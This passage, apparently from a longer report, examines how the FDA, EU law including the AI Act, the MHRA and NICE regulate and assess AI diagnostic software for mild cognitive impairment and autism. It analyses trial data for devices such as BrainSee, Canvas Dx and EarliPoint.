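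In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals from device regulation, provided that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. A program that suggests a diagnosis from a patient's written records might therefore avoid FDA review partly by explaining its recommendations clearly, but an MRI classifier can't, however good its explanatory map is.

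### NEXT-Cue, the second MCI product

In June 2026, the FDA's *TPLC* database, which tracks devices throughout their time on the market, listed BrainSee as the only authorised product of its type. In October the FDA cleared another program, NEXT-Cue. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* (2026), NEXT-Cue analyses brain MRI scans and helps doctors assess whether MCI may progress to Alzheimer's disease within five years.

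A clearance normally means that the company compared its product with a predicate. For NEXT-Cue, the predicate was probably BrainSee, which has the same purpose and covers the same five-year period. If so, NEXT-Cue used the route that Darmiyan's De Novo request opened, and it must meet the special controls in the table, including the requirement for independent test data.

A device cleared through substantial equivalence can have the same weaknesses as its predicate. If the second company also used records from people with five complete years of follow-up, its study could have the same excess of converters and overstate the positive predictive value. The matching results would then look like independent confirmation, although both studies had the same design fault.

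The FDA normally publishes a summary of each clearance. A hospital choosing between the two products should compare how many eligible people each company excluded, what share of those tested developed dementia, and whether either company tested a version without the scan. It should then run both products on data from its own former patients, since results from different study groups are not directly comparable.

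### Autism devices that don't use a scanner

The FDA does not appear to have authorised any brain-imaging classifier for autism. The rules it wrote in 2021 fit such a classifier poorly. They require the label to summarise clinical testing that shows how the device works "as an interpretation of patient behavioral symptomology", and a functional connectivity score is not an interpretation of behaviour. A company with an MRI classifier would probably have to submit its own De Novo request, and the FDA could then write new controls for brain scans.

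Two products that do interpret behaviour have reached the market. Cognoa's device, now called Canvas Dx, is for children aged 18 months to under 6 years whose parents or doctors are concerned about their development. It combines a parent's answers to a questionnaire with answers from a doctor and from trained analysts who watch short videos of the child at home. An algorithm then gives a positive result, a negative result or no result.

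Megerian and colleagues published the main trial in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2022. It included 425 children with developmental concerns at 14 sites, and specialists diagnosed about 29% of them with autism. The reported sensitivity of 98.4% and specificity of 78.9% cover only the 135 children who received a definite result.

| | Autistic | Not autistic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 63 | 15 | 78 |
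| Negative result | 1 | 56 | 57 |
| No result | about 60 | about 230 | 290 |

The device gave no result for 68% of the children. Its sensitivity was 98% among the autistic children who received a result, but about 51% among all the autistic children in the trial.

It is reasonable for Canvas Dx to decline to answer when a case is unclear, because a doctor can refer the child to a specialist. Of its 57 negative results, 56 were correct. But it does little to shorten the queue for assessment if two in three families leave without an answer. A fair comparison with an MRI classifier that always gives an answer would apply the same rule to both, for example by letting the classifier skip the two-thirds of children whose scores are closest to its threshold.

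The second device, EarliPoint from EarliTec Diagnostics, uses a camera to track where a toddler looks while watching short videos of social scenes. Its software compares the child's gaze pattern with those of other children. The FDA cleared it in 2022 for children aged 16 to 30 months, with Cognoa's device as the predicate. The two products work quite differently, which shows that a single De Novo decision can open the market to a wide range of technology.

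Jones and colleagues reported the EarliPoint trial in *JAMA* in 2023. They tested 475 children at six specialist clinics, and the clinicians who made the reference diagnoses did not know the eye-tracking results. The device had a sensitivity of 71.0% and a specificity of 80.7%. The clinicians also recorded whether they were certain of each diagnosis, and the device performed better when they were. Subtracting the children with certain diagnoses from the total gives the results for the rest.

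| | Children | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All children | 475 | 71.0% | 80.7% |
| Clinician certain | 335 | 78.0% | 85.4% |
| Clinician uncertain | 140 | 56% | 68% |

In the uncertain group, where doctors most need help, the test flagged 40 of 71 autistic children and wrongly flagged 22 of the 69 others. If a clinic saw equal numbers of autistic and non-autistic children from this group, 64% of its positive results would be correct. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from the reference standard, since clinicians are more likely to be wrong when they are uncertain. A two-year follow-up, as in the earlier sketch of an autism tool, would help to separate the test's errors from the clinicians'.

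Both trials enrolled children who had developmental concerns or were seen at specialist clinics, and compared the results with expert diagnoses. MRI-based autism classifiers have mostly been tested on the easier task of distinguishing autistic people from typical volunteers. Even so, the one Itahashi and colleagues tested on ABIDE adults had a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 58%, both below EarliPoint's overall results.

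### Guidance on AI and changes to a model

The special controls set requirements for one type of device. The FDA's guidance documents give broader advice, and companies may take a different approach if it satisfies the law. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, but it had not finalized the guidance by the end of that year. The draft recommends that companies describe their training and test data, keep the two separate, report performance for relevant subgroups, and plan how they will monitor the software after launch. It covers AI devices in general, so a developer of an MCI tool has to work out with the FDA details such as the length of follow-up.

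A company must normally file a new 510(k) before making a change to its device that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which could include retraining its classifier. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA authorise some changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". Under the FDA's final guidance of December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes and how the company will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

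A company that wants its MCI software to work with a new scanner could specify in its plan that it will scan 50 volunteers on both the old and new machines. It would release the update only if the average score differed by less than two points and no more than one person crossed the threshold. The FDA would review that test once, and the company could then make the change without another application.

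A plan to retrain the model on new patients is harder to write because checking the update properly takes five years. The company would probably test each new version on stored data from a group of patients whose outcomes it already knows. If it tried many versions on that group and released the best, the group would gradually become part of the training process, as happened with ABIDE. The plan could limit how often the company uses the group, or require a new group of patients every few updates.

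### Qualifying a biomarker for drug trials

The FDA also runs a biomarker qualification programme, through which it decides whether drug developers can rely on a biomarker for a stated purpose, called its context of use. Applicants submit a letter of intent, then a qualification plan, then the full evidence. Once the FDA has qualified a biomarker, any company can use it for that purpose in drug development without justifying that use again. Qualification does not authorise the sale of a test to clinics.

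Predicting decline could be particularly useful in drug trials. If 30% of people with MCI would develop dementia during a trial without the drug, and the drug prevents a quarter of those cases, the trial would need about 1,070 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If researchers enrolled only people with a positive result from a test as accurate as BrainSee was in its study, 89% would develop dementia without the drug, and about 100 people would be enough. The researchers would have to test about 420 people to find those 100, and the drug would still have to prevent a quarter of cases.

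False negatives are less serious when a biomarker is used to select trial participants, because a person who misses the trial still receives ordinary care. This is one reason a biomarker might be good enough for trial selection before it is good enough for advising patients. Darmiyan also expects its postmarket study to help drug companies choose trial participants.

In 2016 the FDA qualified an imaging biomarker for a similar purpose. It accepted total kidney volume, measured on a scan and combined with age and kidney function, for selecting people with an inherited kidney disease whose condition was likely to worsen. BrainSee's formula also combines a volume from a scan with age and a measure of brain function.

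Autism research has not reached that point with MRI. In 2019 the FDA accepted an EEG measure of the brain's response to faces into the programme. Researchers had proposed using it to form more uniform groups in autism trials. Acceptance allowed them to continue developing the evidence, but did not mean the measure was ready to use.

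## What European and British rules require

An American authorisation does not let a company sell its classifier in Europe, and the European Union has no single agency equivalent to the FDA for devices. Instead, notified bodies, which are organisations appointed by national authorities, check most diagnostic software. If the software passes, the manufacturer can put a CE mark on it and sell it throughout the EU.

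### Three kinds of evidence

Manufacturers organise their evidence by a scheme from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. The scheme divides the clinical evaluation of software into valid clinical association, analytical validation and clinical validation (IMDRF, 2017). According to Chen's *SaMD Clinical Evaluation* (2026), the FDA withdrew its own guidance on the subject in January 2026. The EU still uses the scheme, with the last two parts renamed, in the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Clinical Evaluation (MDR) / Performance Evaluation (IVDR) of Medical Device Software* (2020). The group consists of representatives of the member states, and its guidance is not legally binding.

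| Kind of evidence | What the manufacturer must show | Where the evidence can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Valid clinical association | The software's output is linked to the condition | Published research, professional guidelines, early studies, new clinical data |
| Technical performance | The software turns the input into the intended output accurately and reliably | Software tests, reference databases, stored patient data |
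| Clinical performance | The output is clinically relevant for the intended patients, users and purpose | Tests of the software, or of an equivalent device, in the target population |

Published neuroscience belongs in the first row, as evidence of a clinical association. Studies showing that the hippocampus shrinks in Alzheimer's disease support the idea that a score based on its volume could track the disease. These studies didn't test the software, so they can't show whether it measures the hippocampus correctly on a new scanner or how many patients it misclassifies. The MDCG allows clinical performance results to strengthen the case for a clinical association, but it doesn't provide for using evidence of an association to support clinical performance.

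Even the first row requires more than a list of plausible brain regions, because the association must be between the condition and the software's output. A classifier's output is a score computed from thousands of measurements. An explanation map could help connect that score to published research if the map is accurate and the classifier does not use the highlighted region only to cancel noise. Agreement between the map and published research can therefore provide only part of one of the three kinds of evidence.

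How much a manufacturer can rely on published research depends on what it claims its software does. One of the MDCG's worked examples is an app that measures sleep quality and predicts whether a breathing treatment for sleep apnoea will succeed. Research already links sleep quality to general wellbeing but not to the success of the treatment, so the manufacturer has to test that prediction on patient data. Another example is software that outlines organs on CT scans, for which published research, technical tests and a check that users can operate the software may be enough.

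A program that reports the volume of the hippocampus resembles the organ software, and one that predicts dementia from that volume resembles the sleep app. As in the United States, a company can avoid the harder test by selling only the measurement.

### An autism classifier and an MCI classifier compared

The Plymouth autism classifier and BrainSee are useful to compare, although the Plymouth team presents its model as an early prototype, not a product.

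| | Plymouth autism classifier | BrainSee |
|---|---|---|
| Valid clinical association | Weak: studies of autism disagree about which regions differ, though gene research gives the visual cortex some support | Strong: shrinkage and low cognitive scores often precede dementia |
| Technical performance | Cross-validation within ABIDE I, with no test on a new collection | Tests of precision and reproducibility, which the FDA's controls require |
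| Clinical performance | None in children whose diagnosis is in doubt | Retrospective results for 198 people with amnestic MCI |

For the Plymouth model, a perfect explanation map would improve only the first row. Even if the team ruled out leakage, the 98.2% accuracy would not fill the third row, because the participants were volunteers with settled diagnoses.

BrainSee has evidence in all three rows, but a notified body could reasonably ask for more in the third. The MDCG advises that a prospective study "may be required" for software that predicts a patient's future state. It accepts retrospective analysis in other situations if the data are good enough and come from the target population. Darmiyan's study was retrospective and left out 209 of 407 eligible people.

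The MDCG accepts that the benefit of such software may lie in giving accurate medical information, so manufacturers would not need to show that either product helps patients live longer or better. They must still weigh benefits against risks given current medical practice, which for MCI now includes blood tests for amyloid.

### Risk classes and notified bodies

The EU sorts medical devices into four risk classes, from class I, the lowest, through IIa and IIb to class III, according to *Qualification and classification of medical devices* from the Irish regulator, HPRA. Rule 11 sets the class of diagnostic software, which depends on how badly a decision based on wrong information could harm the patient, according to guidance on the European Commission's website.

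| Possible harm from a wrong decision | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible deterioration | III |
| Serious deterioration, or surgery | IIb |
| Anything less | IIa |

The EU guidance MDCG 2019-11 assigns software that looks for melanoma in images to class III. The European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025) announced a new edition in June 2025, but the structure of Rule 11 stayed the same, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11*.

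An MCI classifier's class could depend on its intended use. If a specialist uses the score to choose between a review in six months and one in a year, class IIa or IIb seems likely. If the specialist uses it to decide who receives lecanemab or donanemab, a wrong score could expose a patient to bleeding in the brain or withhold a drug that slows an irreversible disease, which would be a good argument for class III. An autism classifier is harder to place. A manufacturer could point to the specialist's own assessment and argue for class IIa, while a notified body might consider years without support after a missed diagnosis a serious harm.

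Manufacturers of most class I devices certify themselves. For class IIa and above, a notified body examines the manufacturer's quality system and technical documents. It checks the documents for every class III device but only for a sample of class IIa and IIb devices. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays its fees.

EU law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for class III and implantable devices. A hospital considering a class IIa classifier may therefore find no public equivalent of the FDA summary that disclosed the 209 exclusions, and would have to ask the manufacturer for the study.

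A 2021 review by Pemberton and colleagues, *Technical and clinical validation of commercial automated volumetric MRI tools for dementia diagnosis*, found 17 programs with regulatory approval that measure brain volumes. Eleven companies had published some technical validation, but only four had published clinical validation in people with dementia.

### When existing literature can replace a new study

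The Medical Device Regulation, which the European Union adopted in 2017, lets a manufacturer rely on published studies of another product only after showing that the two are equivalent. Article 61 covers research on the "safety, performance, design characteristics and intended purpose" of a device, so a brain-imaging study that tested no device doesn't qualify as performance data. A manufacturer that shows equivalence must still carry out a clinical evaluation (MDCG, 2020), but can include data on the other device in it.

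A manufacturer would find it hard to show that two autism classifiers are equivalent. Both might use functional connectivity and reach 70% accuracy on ABIDE, yet misclassify different people. To show that they perform alike in the clinic, the manufacturer would probably have to run both on the same patients, which would be a new study of its own product.

For classes IIa and IIb, the law doesn't automatically require a new clinical investigation, so stored scans from suitable patients may be enough. Class III devices need a new investigation, with a few exceptions. A manufacturer can avoid one for a modified version of its own product if the notified body agrees that the two versions are equivalent and the original evidence is sufficient. To rely on a competitor's product, the manufacturer also needs a contract, which few companies would sign, giving it continuing access to the competitor's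 technical documents.

Article 61 also requires manufacturers to keep updating the evaluation after launch. The MDCG advises them to consider repeating the clinical validation for each new software release, and to record their reasons if they don't.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, treats an AI medical device as high-risk if a notified body has to assess it. Classifiers in class IIa or above will therefore have to meet both laws. Four of the Act's requirements matter most here:

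- **Data quality.** Training, validation and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system is for. ABIDE, which is mostly male, would be a poor basis for a tool meant for girls as well as boys.
- **Transparency.** Doctors must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately.
- **Human oversight.** A person must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it.
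- **Accuracy.** The manufacturer must achieve an appropriate level and state it in the instructions. The Act sets no minimum figure.

None of these requirements applies to medical devices yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national assessment systems. The business federation FEDIL lists the old and new dates and reports that the change took effect on 27 July.

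| High-risk systems | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms the new dates, and the law firm CMS lists medical devices among the products with the later date. The Act also has a grace period for systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, but a system loses it if its design changes significantly. A company that sells a classifier before August 2028 and later rebuilds it could therefore lose the grace period.

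The content of the rules may change again before 2028. The Omnibus lets the European Commission limit duplicate AI Act requirements, including those on data, transparency, oversight and accuracy, where device law already gives equal protection. The Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Parliament had wanted to go further and move the AI requirements into device law, but the Council, which represents the member states, insisted on keeping both sets of rules, according to MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association. Health Action International's *Medical AI at risk* had argued against moving medical devices out of the Act's main regime, because the devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose most of the obligations that go with it.

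The dispute has moved to a wider revision of device law, which the European Commission (2025) proposed in December 2025. Device rules would become the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). Sebastian Fischer of the testing company TÜV SÜD expects the AI requirements to move into an annex of the device regulations, according to a report by the professional society RAPS. Parliament's health committee has kept most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament is expected to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Unless the revision changes the AI Act, the date for devices remains August 2028.

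### Whether an explanation map would count as transparency

The AI Act's transparency requirements mostly concern written information. Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may be unsafe and, where appropriate, its performance in particular groups. The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", the system's technical ability to explain its output. A manufacturer can therefore comply without supplying an explanatory map, and must give error rates even if it supplies one.

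The article on human oversight mentions that interpretation tools may help a doctor understand the output. That is true of a marked bleed, which a radiologist can check, but much less so of a map showing which brain regions influenced an autism prediction. Under the same article, users should stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. A persuasive map could strengthen that tendency, so the manufacturer would need to test how doctors perform with it.

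The Act does not give patients a right to a map either. Its right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk AI covers stand-alone systems, not those that are high-risk because they are medical devices.

IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (April 2026) treats human oversight as a concern throughout a device's life and places clinical evaluation within verification and validation.

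### The British regulator

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices in Great Britain, while Northern Ireland follows EU device rules. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. AI devices come under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives. These regulations put some diagnostic software in the lowest class, which manufacturers can certify without an outside assessment. The MHRA has planned since 2022 to move more software into higher classes.

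Many products enter the British market with a CE mark, which Great Britain accepts until 2028 or 2030, depending on the device. In 2025 the MHRA said it would consult on accepting CE marks indefinitely. Since June 2025, Britain has applied stricter rules to devices after their launch, including a 15-day limit for reporting serious incidents. The MHRA also runs AI Airlock, which uses real products to test difficult regulatory questions. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to recommend new rules for AI in healthcare, with advice due in 2026.

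The MHRA has paid more attention to explanations than the FDA has in its rules for MCI software. Its 2022 programme included Project Glass Box, which covered how people interpret AI devices and how this affects safety. In 2021 the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices, one of which is to focus on the performance of the "human-AI team". By that principle, the value of an explanation map depends on whether doctors make better decisions with it.

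### What NICE asks about benefit and cost

A product that is legal to sell may still be a poor purchase for the NHS. NICE advises the NHS on technologies, and in 2022 it revised its evidence standards framework for digital tools to cover AI better. The framework's 21 standards cover design, the value a company claims for its product, performance, cost and deployment.

Several UK standards cover more than accuracy. The company should describe current care and how the tool would change it, then support its claims with a study that compares the tool with that care in a setting relevant to the UK. It should show that the benefits occur in ordinary practice and agree a plan for monitoring performance over time. It should also estimate the effect on NHS budgets, and supply a full cost-effectiveness analysis if the financial risk is high.

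NICE measures health gains in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. Suppose MCI software costs £100 per patient and 1,000 patients use it, for a total of £100,000. At £20,000 per QALY, the lower end of the range NICE long used, the software would have to produce five QALYs. If it improved decisions for only 50 patients, each would need to gain a tenth of a QALY, or about five weeks in full health. Harm from false alarms would raise the required gain, and savings in appointments would lower it.

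An autism classifier would have to do better, because most children would need an extra scan. If the scan cost £250 and the software £100, testing 1,000 children would cost £350,000, and the required gain would be 17.5 QALYs. The company's best chance might be to show that the tool saves specialists' time.

The benefit also depends on what the NHS can offer after a positive result. In June 2025 NICE's final draft guidance rejected lecanemab and donanemab as poor value, and their makers appealed. If the NHS doesn't provide such drugs, an MCI score can't help patients by selecting them for treatment, and the company would have to base its claim of benefit on better planning or follow-up.

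NICE does not appear to have recommended any MRI classifier for predicting dementia or any brain-scan tool for autism, and there seems to be no EU-wide assessment of these tools. The EU began joint health technology assessments of devices in 2026, but they cover only selected implants, some devices that deliver or remove medicines, and high-risk laboratory tests.

The closest British precedent is QbTest, a computer task for assessing ADHD that uses a camera to track the person's movements. In 2024 NICE recommended it as an option to help diagnose people aged 6 to 17. Hollis and colleagues tested it in a randomised trial, published in 2018, in which 250 young people took the test but only half of their clinicians saw the report. After six months, 76% of the patients whose clinicians saw the report had received a diagnostic decision, compared with 50% of the others, and the researchers found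 no loss of diagnostic accuracy. The developers of an autism classifier could use the same design, scanning every child whose diagnosis is uncertain and showing the score to half of the clinicians.
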